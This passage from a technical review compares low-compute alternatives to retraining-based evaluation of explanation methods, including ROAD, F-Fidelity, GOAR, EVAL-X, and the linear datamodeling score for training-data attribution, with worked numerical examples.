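When some of the neighbours are deleted too, ROAD has to solve the equations for all the deleted pixels together. Suppose two adjacent pixels, p and q, are deleted on either side of a vertical edge, with brightness 0.2 everywhere to the left and 0.8 everywhere to the right. The equations reduce to p = 0.267 + q/6 and q = 0.567 + p/6, so p is 0.37 and q is 0.63. The edge is still there but blurred. ROAD then adds a little random noise so that a model cannot detect filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

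The filled images look more like the original ones, which also reduces the need for retraining. ROAD therefore runs the original model on the filled test images and records its accuracy. This needs no explanations for the training images. Rong and colleagues timed four versions of the test on the same hardware, for a single explanation method:

| Filling | With retraining | Without retraining |
|---|---|---|
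| Average colour | 3,903 s (ROAR) | 18 s |
| Neighbours | 4,686 s | 33 s (ROAD) |

For eight methods, the difference between ROAR and ROAD is nearly nine hours versus about four and a half minutes.

Eight explanation methods were compared to test whether skipping retraining changes their ranking. They were integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and three noise-averaged variants of each. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the rankings, including those for Food-101, a dataset of larger photographs of dishes.

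| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour, with and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Average colour, with and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Neighbours, with and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Neighbours, with and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| ROAD and original ROAR, most relevant first | 0.66 | 0.61 |

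With the new filling, retraining makes little difference to the ranking, since ROAD has correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 with a retrained test that uses the same filling. Its correlation with the original ROAR is only 0.66 on CIFAR-10, which for eight methods means that a typical method moves by about two places. Most of this disagreement comes from the filling, because the retrained test with neighbour filling also has a correlation of only 0.68 with ROAR. Someone using ROAD to predict ROAR's ranking can expect a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7, though perfect agreement would not be desirable if the leak makes ROAR's ranking wrong.

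Rong and colleagues' main argument for the new filling is that it makes the two directions of removal agree. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between most relevant first and least relevant first rose from about zero to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. On Food-101, however, the correlation for ROAD was −0.03, lower than the 0.32 for average-colour filling without retraining. They point out that the methods' curves were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. They also note that the two directions may measure different abilities, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels but not the most relevant ones.

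### Fine-tuning once on random masks

Filling from neighbours suits images, but tables of patient records and sentences have nothing like neighbouring pixels with similar values. Another approach is to leave the deletions visible and train the model to handle them. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune (continue training) a copy of the model on inputs with a random part removed, up to 10% by default. The masks do not depend on any explanation, so the copy cannot learn from them to associate a mask's shape with a class, and one fine-tuning is enough for every explanation method in the comparison.

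The test itself never removes more than the copy has learned to handle. If an explanation marks s of an input's d elements as important, F-Fidelity removes a random selection of them, of size

number removed = min(αs, βd)

where α is 0.5 and β is 0.1 by default. In an image with 1,024 pixels, the most it can remove is 102. If the explanation marks 100 pixels, the test removes 50 of them, and if it marks 500, the test removes 102 instead of 250. The score is the fall in accuracy, averaged over 50 random selections. A companion score removes elements from the unmarked part in the same way, and there a good explanation should cause little or no fall.

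This replaces 200 training runs with one fine-tuning, but it can require many queries. Zheng and colleagues varied the share of marked elements from 5% to 95% in 19 steps. With 50 selections per step for each of the two scores, this takes 1,900 queries per input and explanation method. At ten milliseconds per query, testing 8 methods on 1,000 inputs would take about 42 hours. Using 5 selections instead of 50 would reduce this to about 4 hours and, with this many inputs, probably lose little precision.

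Zheng and colleagues used deliberately degraded explanations as the reference, rather than ROAR. They took an explanation from an established method and made six versions by adding noise to 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of it. If the original explanation is reasonably good, the correct order of the six versions is known. Removing the pixels that a noisier version marks as important should reduce accuracy less, so a perfect test has a Spearman correlation of −1 between noise and score. The table shows the results for two explanation methods, SmoothGrad-squared and Grad-CAM, which highlights coarse regions of an image. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes random selections, but without the fine-tuning or the 10% limit.

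| Explanation and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| SmoothGrad-squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the third row, ROAR ranked the six versions in almost exactly the wrong order, with pure noise near the top. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's poor results to leakage through the masks and possibly to retrained models that did not converge properly. F-Fidelity did best overall, though it was far from perfect in that row. R-Fidelity matched it in the other three rows without any training, so much of the improvement seems to come from removing only a random part of the marked region. When the tests removed the unmarked pixels instead, all four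 ranked the versions perfectly. This was harder on sensor data from boilers, where the correlation (1 is now perfect) was 0.22 for plain removal, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

Masking a small, random part of each input and measuring the drop in accuracy is a quick way to check whether the fine-tuning is necessary. On CIFAR-100, randomly masking 10% of the pixels lowered one model's accuracy from 73% to 42%, while the fine-tuned copy stayed at 73%. On film reviews, masking 10% of the words lowered a model's accuracy only from 82% to 80%, and the removal test ranked the degraded explanations perfectly without fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues recommend this simpler test for models that tolerate masking this well.

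Fine-tuning also makes the test less faithful to the original model, because the explanations describe that model while the test measures a fine-tuned copy. One image model's accuracy on unmasked images fell from 50% to 47% after fine-tuning, and masking more during fine-tuning made the copy agree less with the original.

The degraded-explanation test is also easier than the task researchers usually face. It compares versions of one explanation that differ only in noise, whereas two real methods may make different kinds of error and have similar overall quality. Ordering the noisy versions correctly is a minimum requirement for a faithfulness measure, and ROAR failed to do even that.

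### Larger deletions and models that accept masks

*IROF*, by Rieger and Hansen (2020), keeps the original model but deletes whole segments of an image instead of single pixels. It divides the image into segments of similar colour, averages the importance scores within each one, and replaces the segments with an average colour, starting with the most important. A model can often infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole segment. The test also needs far fewer queries, since an image with 100 segments takes only 100 deletions. However, it cannot distinguish explanations that differ only within segments, and large patches of uniform colour are still unlike the images the model was trained on.

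Developers can avoid the mismatch between the original and a fine-tuned copy by training the model to accept masks before they deploy it. Some language models learn by predicting hidden words, so they already have a symbol for a missing word. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tune such a model for its task on a mixture of complete texts and texts with random words masked. The removal test then queries the same model that users receive and needs no further training. This only helps people who control the model's training. To test an existing model, people would have to fine-tune a copy, as in F-Fidelity, or train a separate evaluator, such as EVAL-X.

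### Negative scores

Another problem with ROAR is how it treats pixels with negative importance scores. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that a test that deletes the highest-scoring pixels first deletes these pixels last, even though they can contain a lot of information about the class. Suppose a classifier's raw scores are 2 for "kite" and 0 for "hawk", which gives "kite" a probability of 88%. Adding a patch of wing raises the raw scores to 3 and 2. The wing is evidence for a kite but stronger evidence for a hawk, so the probability of "kite" falls to 73% and the wing gets a negative importance score. ROAR therefore leaves the wing in the image, where it helps the retrained model recognise the kite.

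Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scored pixels and deleting the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better attribution. To save computation, they fine-tune only the model's last layer, which turns its internal features into class scores. They estimate that fine-tuning with 10% of the training images and 10% of the training passes is 100 times faster than full retraining. Freezing the other layers also keeps the tested model closer to the original.

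On three small datasets, integrated gradients came first in every version of the keeping test, while its rank under ROAR varied from best to worst. Cai and colleagues regard this as a success because theory favours integrated gradients over the two simpler gradient methods they tried. This is weak evidence for the test, because it assumes that integrated gradients is more faithful, which the test is supposed to determine. Their ImageNet experiments also show the limits of that assumption, since integrated gradients clearly beat a random ranking on one type of network but was almost indistinguishable from one on another. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels, with full retraining, and found that the scores were too close to tell the methods apart.

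### Mask shape and pixel coordinates

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, question whether a better ROAR score means a more faithful explanation at all. They start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem according to which processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let A be the importance map for an input X, Z the model and explanation method that produced it, and Ã a blurred copy of A. Then

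I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Blurring a map cannot make it more informative about the model. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from several explanation methods and baselines on three image datasets, and compared their ROAR and ROAD scores before and after. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A different smoothing operation improved them in 74 and 76 comparisons, respectively.

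The improved scores could still be right. Even though blurring adds no information, it could remove noise from a map and move important pixels up the ranking. Song and colleagues' comparison of two random baselines is more convincing, because neither contains any information about the model. On a dataset of bird photographs, deleting a random 50% of the pixels left retrained models with 71% accuracy, while deleting a random rectangle that covered 50% of the image left them with 28%. Retrained models can reconstruct much of what scattered pixels contained, but not the contents of a large block. Across explanation methods, the smoothness of the masks alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

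Their paper also gives a case in which a faithful explanation scores worse than an uninformative one. An image has two pixels, and the label depends only on the first. Some models rely on the first pixel and others, mistakenly, on the second. A faithful explanation of a mistaken model marks the second pixel, but a model retrained without that pixel can still predict the label from the first. An "explanation" that always marks the first pixel, regardless of the model, therefore gets a better score. ROAR here measures which pixels are useful for the task, which matches faithfulness only if the model uses those pixels.

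Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object that deleting whole pixels ignores the relative sizes of the importance scores. In their main example, the data has 64 features, each with a variance of 0.3 and an average of 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The correct explanation gives every feature the same importance. Park and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to this explanation and found that ROAR and ROAD could not distinguish the good explanations from the bad. A single remaining feature identifies the class about 97% of the time, so accuracy hardly falls until every feature is deleted. Any order of deletion works equally well here, so the rankings should get equal ROAR scores. The equal scores are a failure only if the sizes of the importance scores matter, and Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable when the aim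 is just to rank them.

Their alternative, GOAR, subtracts the whole explanation from the input in small steps. Because the altered input may look unnatural, GOAR uses a diffusion model to make it more realistic, then retrains the classifier and counts the inputs it has misclassified at any stage so far. They tested GOAR on three tabular datasets with simple models whose true feature importances are available, using six measures of how well an explanation matches those importances. GOAR's scores correlated positively with all six measures on every dataset, with correlations from 0.15 to 1.00. ROAR's correlations were all negative, from −0.37 to −0.92. GOAR still requires retraining and also needs a diffusion model, so it isn't a low-compute proxy, but these results are another reason to doubt ROAR as a reference.

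### Validating a proxy against ROAR

These problems make agreement with ROAR difficult to interpret. Suppose each method's ROAR score is the sum of three independent parts: faithfulness and mask smoothness, each with variance 1, and noise with variance 0.5. One proxy depends on smoothness in the same way, and another does not. Each proxy has its own noise, also with variance 0.5.

| Proxy | Correlation with ROAR | Correlation with faithfulness |
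|---|---|---|
| Depends on smoothness | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Does not depend on smoothness | 0.52 | 0.82 |

The proxy that shares ROAR's bias scores much better against ROAR but measures faithfulness less well. ROAD's correlation with ROAR is 0.66. Some of the disagreement may come from ROAD's fix for the leak, and some of the agreement may come from the preference for smooth masks, which Song and colleagues found in both tests.

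The degraded-explanation test avoids using ROAR as a reference, but it does not rule out a bias toward smooth maps either. Adding noise to an importance map makes it both less faithful and less smooth, so a test that merely gave smoother maps higher scores could still rank the versions correctly.

Adding controls to the comparison is a more direct check. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the masks alongside the ROAR scores. Researchers can also score a random rectangle and a blurred copy of each importance map as if they were explanation methods. With ROAD, each control takes about half a minute on hardware like Rong and colleagues'. If the rectangle beats a real method, mask shape affects the scores enough to reverse rankings on that dataset.

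## Testing training-data attributions with few or no retrainings

Researchers can test training-data attribution more directly than input attribution, because they can retrain the model without some training examples and see how the output changes. The effect of a single example is usually too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs, so they leave out large random subsets of the data. The standard score based on this test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), requires dozens to hundreds of retrainings.

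### The linear datamodeling score

Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced the LDS in 2023 along with TRAK, an attribution method that uses a model's gradients. It works as follows:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, typically half the size of the full set.
2. Train the model on each subset, often several times with different random seeds, and record its average output on a test input.
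3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute Spearman's correlation between the sums and the outputs, and average it over many test inputs.

With τᵢ for the score of training example i and Sⱼ for the j-th subset, the score for one test input is

LDS = Spearman over j of [ sum of τᵢ for i in Sⱼ , average output after training on Sⱼ ]

Suppose a bird classifier is trained on six photographs, a to f, and the test input is a photograph of a heron. An attribution method gives the six photographs scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.4 for their effect on the classifier's raw score for "heron". Photograph f is a heron mislabelled "crane".

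| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Output after retraining | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1.0 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| a, b, f | 0.4 | 3 | 1.4 | 2 | 1 |
| b, c, d | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| a, e, f | 0.0 | 4 | −0.3 | 5 | 1 |
| c, d, f | −0.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 4, so the LDS is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If training on a, b and f with another random seed had given 0.7 instead of 1.4, the same attribution would have had an LDS of 0.9.

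The subsets do not depend on the attribution, so one set of retrained models can test any number of methods, whereas ROAR needs new models for each method. Researchers can also share the models. The benchmarks in the software library *dattri* (2024) use 50 models trained on random halves of the data, and later studies have reused these models. A new model or dataset still requires new training runs. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) trained 192 models, using three seeds for each of 64 subsets. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets, also with several seeds each, and *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) retrained a language model 400 times.

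### Few subsets and noisy training

For a single test input, the LDS is as noisy as a faithfulness correlation with the same number of subsets. If the true correlation is near zero, the standard error is about 0.14 for 50 subsets and 0.05 for 400. Averaging over test inputs reduces the noise less for the LDS, because all the inputs share the same retrained models. Quirke and colleagues used 400 retrainings and averaged over 50 test inputs. Two of their methods scored 0.257 and 0.184, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.015. With 50 retrainings, the intervals would be about ±0.04 and would overlap.

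Training noise lowers the score as well as blurring it. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for Pearson's correlation, and Spearman's behaves similarly. With R training runs per subset,

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + v/R)

where v is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. The table applies the formula to a true correlation of 0.40, using their median estimates of v.

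| Model and dataset | v | Measured with 1 run | Measured with 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| BERT, questions paired with sentences (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

For any one test input, the noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor, so it does not by itself change their order. But it narrows the gaps between methods while the sampling error stays about the same, which makes it easier to rank two methods in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10 with one run per subset, a true gap of 0.06 shrinks to less than 0.03, and keeping the risk of a wrong ranking the same then requires over four times as many subsets. LDS values from papers that used different numbers of runs per subset are also not directly comparable.

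Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by training at least two models per subset. They estimate the noise variance from the differences between runs on the same subset, then subtract the noise's contribution from the variance of the average outputs. On CIFAR-10, the noise variance is 3.43 times the variance between subsets. If the variance between subsets is 1, the averages of two runs have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715. Removing the noise leaves 1, so the corrected correlation is √2.715 = 1.65 times the raw one. They can also use these estimates to reproduce the score that five runs per subset would give, for comparison with earlier papers. Across three datasets, this took two to five times fewer retrainings than doing all five runs.

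Spearman's correlation also has a downward bias when there are few subsets. If ρ is the measured Spearman correlation and τ is Kendall's, an unbiased estimate is

corrected LDS = ( (M + 1)ρ − 3τ ) / (M − 2)

For weak correlations, the bias is about 20% of the true value with 4 subsets and 3% with 32. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it. In the bird example, Kendall's correlation is 0.6, so the corrected LDS is (4.8 − 1.8)/3 = 1.0. This large jump shows how little we can conclude from five subsets. Like the training noise, this bias affects all methods similarly, so correcting it changes the size of the scores more than the ranking of the methods.

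Noise in the attributions can change how methods rank, because many methods average their scores over several trained models and noisier methods gain more from this. To predict the LDS with E models, Vary and colleagues multiply the LDS with K models by √((1 + c/K)/(1 + c/E)), where c is the attribution's ratio of noise to signal. Suppose method A scores 0.20 with two models and has c = 4, while method B scores 0.25 with two models and has c = 0.2. With 20 models, A would reach 0.32 and B only 0.26. Vary and colleagues' predictions, mostly made from two models, came within 0.008 of the measured scores.

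### Choosing a regularisation strength without retraining

An influence function estimates from gradients how the model would change if a training example had more or less weight. In one common version, the score of training example i is

τᵢ = −gᵀ (F + λI)⁻¹ gᵢ

Here g is the gradient of the model's output on the test input, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and F is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the training data. F is close to zero in some directions of parameter space, so its inverse would multiply the gradients there by a huge number. The regularisation strength λ limits this.

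*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one influence function. A comparison at default settings may therefore reflect the defaults more than the methods. TRAK's default is λ = 0, and earlier work had found, puzzlingly, that its LDS could fall when it kept more detail from the gradients. Wang and colleagues found that more detail raised the LDS once they had tuned λ.

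They also proposed a way to choose λ using only the trained model. For k = 1, 2 and 3, let

t_k = gᵀ (F + λI)⁻ᵏ F g

Their surrogate indicator is

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ t₃)

The inverse amplifies each direction by a factor of 1/(μ + λ), where μ is the strength of F in that direction. The indicator is the average amplification divided by its root mean square, with each direction weighted by its contribution to t₁. It is near 1 when λ is so large that the inverse amplifies all directions about equally, and low when the inverse amplifies a few weak directions far more than the rest.

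Suppose F has a strength of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the squared components of g are also 1 and 0.01.

| λ | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The rule is to average ξ over a set of test inputs for each candidate λ and pick the λ whose average is nearest 0.5. Here, that λ is 0.02.

The value 0.5 comes from experiments. Wang and colleagues proved that a version of the LDS keeps rising with λ as long as ξ stays below a second quantity, but computing that quantity requires retrained models, so they replaced it with a constant. Setting the constant to 0.5 worked well, and so did 0.4 and 0.6, because ξ changes steeply in that range and all three values lead to similar choices of λ.

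They tested the rule in six settings:

| Model | Task | Dimensions kept from the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 512 |
| Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | All |
| Small neural network | Handwritten digits | 512 |
| Small neural network | Handwritten digits | 4,096 |
| ResNet-9 | Cats and dogs | 4,096 |
| Music Transformer | Piano music | 4,096 |

In each, they plotted the LDS against λ for the influence function above and for TRAK. The λ chosen by the rule generally did much better than λ = 0 and was often close to the best value. They also tried setting λ to a fixed percentile of F's strengths, but no single percentile worked well everywhere.

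Researchers can use the indicator to tune λ within one family of methods, but not to rank unrelated methods. Its formula contains no retrained outputs, so two methods could both have ξ = 0.5 even if one has an LDS of 0.40 and the other 0.05. A method that scores training examples by their text similarity to the test input has no λ, and therefore no ξ. Tuning λ with the indicator makes a later comparison between methods fairer, but researchers still need a test such as the LDS to make that comparison. If they already have the retrained models for that test, they can also use them to tune λ directly.

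### Retraining smaller models

Another way to save computation is to retrain a smaller model on each subset. This works only if a change in the training data affects small and large models similarly. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten training sets that differed in source or selection method, then compared the models' losses on six test sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally tracked those of models with 760 million closely, although training the smaller models took 175 times less computation. On some tasks, the small models' losses rose and fell with the large model's even when the small models did no better than random guessing.

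Agreement was weaker for models with 40 million parameters, which took 370 times less computation. They still agreed well with the large models on four test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of factual questions. On individual test examples, the 57-million-parameter models' agreement with the large models was high for most examples in HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and lower for those in SQuAD.

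This is encouraging but indirect evidence for a small-model LDS. The ten training sets differed greatly, whereas two random halves of one dataset are much alike, so the LDS depends on subtler effects. A small-model LDS could also rank methods wrongly when LDS values are low, even if the two models agree closely. Suppose the small and large models' outputs have a correlation of 0.95 across subsets, and a method's sums have a correlation of 0.30 with the large model's outputs. The sums' correlation with the small model's outputs could then be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.58. Most methods would probably land near the middle of that range, but one that takes its gradients from the small model might have an advantage.

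Researchers have more often used small models to compute the attributions, but tested them on retrained large ones. For image classifiers on ImageNet, Khaddaj and colleagues found that TRAK's LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when they computed attributions with models up to 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the LDS dropped sharply only when the models were more than 1,000 times smaller.

The type of network can matter more than its size. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) computed TRAK scores on various substitute models and tested them against 50 retrained copies of a ResNet-9.

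| Substitute model | Size relative to the target | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Same network | 1 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 with more layers | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Tiny ResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 |

Training the substitutes to imitate the target made their outputs more similar to the target's but barely raised the LDS (from 0.099 to 0.105 for ResNet-18). TRAK depends on gradients, and models with similar outputs can have different gradients.

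In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues computed attributions for a fine-tuned GPT-2. Attributions computed with the original GPT-2, which had not been trained on the fine-tuning data, got an LDS of 0.18, compared with 0.16 for those computed with the fine-tuned model. This is possible because the LDS tests how data affects models trained in a certain way, on average over random seeds, and not whether an attribution explains one particular trained model. If a classifier mistakes a heron for a crane only because of the order in which it saw its training photographs, a correct explanation of that mistake may get a low LDS. Retraining with the same seed and data order, which Quirke and colleagues' software supports, ties the test more closely to a single training run.

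### Retrieval tests

For models too large to retrain even a few times, Quirke and colleagues provide a retrieval test that needs no retraining. It uses a synthetic set of facts to check whether an attribution method gives high scores to the training facts that logically entail an answer. Suppose a model correctly answers that Ada works in Lyon, and the training data contains "Ada works for Corvin" and "Corvin's only office is in Lyon". If a method ranks these facts second and seventh among all training examples, its reciprocal rank is 1/2, because the first relevant fact is in second place. Its recall is 1/2 for the top five examples and 1 for the top ten. The test averages these measures over many questions.

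In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test alongside the LDS, checking whether the highest-scoring training example had the same label as the test example. The label was the task type in FLAN, the source dataset in Tulu, and whether a response was safe in SafeRLHF. GTE-Small is a general text-similarity model, and LoGra is an influence function with compressed gradients. AirRep, their own method, is a version of GTE-Small trained to predict the results of retraining.

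| Method | FLAN, same label | FLAN, LDS | Tulu, same label | Tulu, LDS | SafeRLHF, same label | SafeRLHF, LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 86% | 0.21 | 88% | 0.15 | 87% | 0.46 |
| LoGra, less compression | 85% | 0.20 | 86% | 0.15 | 83% | 0.27 |
| LoGra, more compression | 72% | 0.13 | 77% | 0.10 | 78% | 0.25 |
| GTE-Small | 51% | 0.01 | 77% | 0.01 | 91% | 0.27 |

On FLAN, the retrieval test and LDS rank the methods in the same order. On Tulu, GTE-Small ties with the more compressed LoGra at retrieval even though its LDS is close to zero. On SafeRLHF, GTE-Small comes first at retrieval, but its LDS is 0.19 below that of the best method.

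GTE-Small never uses the model whose behaviour it is supposed to explain, so a method can pass a retrieval test by matching texts alone. A relevant fact may have had no effect on the answer. If the training data states twenty times that Corvin's office is in Lyon, removing one of those statements will probably change nothing. The model may also have learned how to combine two facts from examples that entail nothing about Ada, and removing those examples could make it fail. Retrieval tests measure only the top of the ranking, while the LDS depends on the scores of all the examples, including negative scores.

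A single retraining can test whether the top-ranked training data matters. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on data that included biosecurity texts, then retrained it without the 10% of tokens that had the highest attribution scores. Its loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. Comparing eight methods this way would take nine retrainings, including the random baseline. This would identify a method that does no better than chance, but two good methods might differ by less than the noise between training runs.

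### When the effects do not add up

The LDS adds up the scores in each subset, which assumes that an example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training data. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) proves that any prediction made by adding fixed scores treats examples this way. But in real training data, two examples can each make the other redundant, like the words "winner" and "prize" in the spam filter.

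In extreme cases, the LDS cannot distinguish good attributions from bad ones. Suppose a question requires two facts. Documents 1 and 2 both contain the first fact, and documents 3 and 4 both contain the second. The model answers correctly if its training data includes at least one document from each pair. There are six ways to train on half of the documents:

| Half | Opposite half | Model's answer in both cases |
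|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | Wrong |
| 1, 3 | 2, 4 | Right |
| 1, 4 | 2, 3 | Right |

Whatever scores a method gives the documents, the sums for two opposite halves add up to the same total, so if one half ranks above the middle, the other ranks equally far below it. Because both halves lead to the same answer, their effects cancel, and the LDS is zero for every attribution method (or undefined, if all the sums are equal).

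Heidari and colleagues built a less extreme version with 24 groups of training examples, several of which taught the same relation. They trained a small transformer on each of many subsets and fitted models to predict the results. Doubling the number of subsets from 512 to 1,024 reduced the normalised squared error of the best additive scores only from 0.687 to 0.669, while a model that allowed interactions reached 0.071. The additive assumption mattered less in a fine-tuning task with a 7-billion-parameter language model, where additive scores explained 58% of the variance in results on new subsets and a single model with interactions explained 67%.

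An attribution can be exactly right about single removals and still be useless for predicting the effects of larger ones. In a version with 12 groups, two groups taught each relation, so removing any one group from the full set changed nothing. The correct leave-one-out scores were all zero and gave no information about which subsets would work.

Researchers can still use the retrained models to test methods that account for interactions if they replace the sum with the method's own prediction for the whole subset. Sun and colleagues did this with AirRep, which gives more weight to the examples most relevant to the test input. Its average LDS over four datasets was 0.26, compared with 0.20 for a version that weighted all examples equally.

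## Training one evaluator to score any selection of features

ROAR needs new models for every explanation method because each model learns to predict from only one method's altered inputs. A model that could predict from any selection of features would serve for all of them. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, train such a model, which they call EVAL-X:

1. Take a training example and flip a coin for each feature. On heads, keep the feature. On tails, replace it with a mask symbol, a value that never occurs in the data.
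2. Train the evaluator to predict the example's label from what remains, with new coin flips each time the example comes up.
3. For each explanation method, keep only the features it selects in each test input, mask the rest, and record how accurately the evaluator predicts the labels.

Training maximises

average over examples (x, y) and random masks r of log q( y | m(x, r) )

where m(x, r) is the masked input and q is the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label. This average is highest when q equals the true probability of the label given the visible features. A perfect evaluator would therefore match a separate model trained on each possible selection.

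If an explanation gives importance scores instead of a selection, the test can keep the top-scored features. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) kept the top n% for values of n from 0 to 100 and averaged the log-probability of the correct label. They compared up to ten methods this way on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries, with one evaluator for each dataset.

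Comparing 8 methods at 5 levels of deletion takes 200 trainings with ROAR. With a single evaluator, it takes one training and 40,000 queries for 1,000 test inputs, and the queries take about seven minutes at ten milliseconds each. A ninth method would add 25 trainings to ROAR but only 5,000 queries here. Training the evaluator may take longer than one of ROAR's trainings, because predicting from any selection of features is harder.

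### Explanations that encode the prediction

Some explanation methods train a selector, which picks features, together with a classifier that receives only those features. The selector can then work out the answer itself and pass it to the classifier through its choice of features. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a selector that keeps only a full stop when the prediction is positive and only a comma when it is negative. Suppose this selector labels film reviews correctly, half of the reviews are positive, and every review contains both marks.

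| What remains of the review | Share positive, selector's choices | Share positive, random masks |
|---|---|---|
| A full stop | 100% | 50% |
| A comma | 0% | 50% |

A model trained on the selector's choices learns the code and predicts every label correctly, even though punctuation carries no information about the film. EVAL-X is trained on random masks, which leave a lone full stop as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, so it learns nothing from the full stop. Its accuracy on the selector's explanations is 50%, which is chance.

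Real methods learn such codes. L2X, INVASE and BASE-X each train a selector and a classifier together. Jethani and colleagues let L2X select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. The choice of one pixel out of 784 can carry 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. The table compares the accuracy of each method's own classifier with that of EVAL-X on the same selections.

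| Method | Own classifier | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X is the team's own method, and its classifier learns from random masks, as EVAL-X does, so some of its lead may come from being trained for a very similar test. Two radiologists also preferred its explanations of chest X-rays, giving it an average rank of 1.08 among the four methods, but their ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

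### Predicting labels or the model's outputs

An evaluator trained on true labels measures how much information a selection contains about the data. The model that the explanations are supposed to describe plays no part in its training. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, instead train an evaluator, which they call a surrogate, to match the target model's outputs. It minimises

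average over inputs x and random masks r of KL( f(x) ‖ p( · | m(x, r) ) )

where f(x) is the target's output on the complete input, p is the surrogate's prediction from the masked one, and KL is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A perfect surrogate gives the target's average output over all complete inputs that share the visible features. Estimating this average by filling in the missing features at random could take a hundred queries per selection, while the surrogate takes one.

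The two kinds of evaluator can rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which are equally common. The bird's shape indicates the right class in 95% of photographs and the background does in 80%, with independent errors. The classifier uses only the background.

| Explanation selects | Accuracy at predicting the label | Accuracy at predicting the classifier's output |
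|---|---|---|
| Shape | 95% | 77% |
| Background | 80% | 100% |

The evaluator trained on labels prefers the explanation that selects the shape, which the classifier ignores, so only the evaluator trained on the classifier's outputs is suitable for measuring faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* likewise scores how much of the task an explanation retains separately from how well it reproduces the model's predictions.

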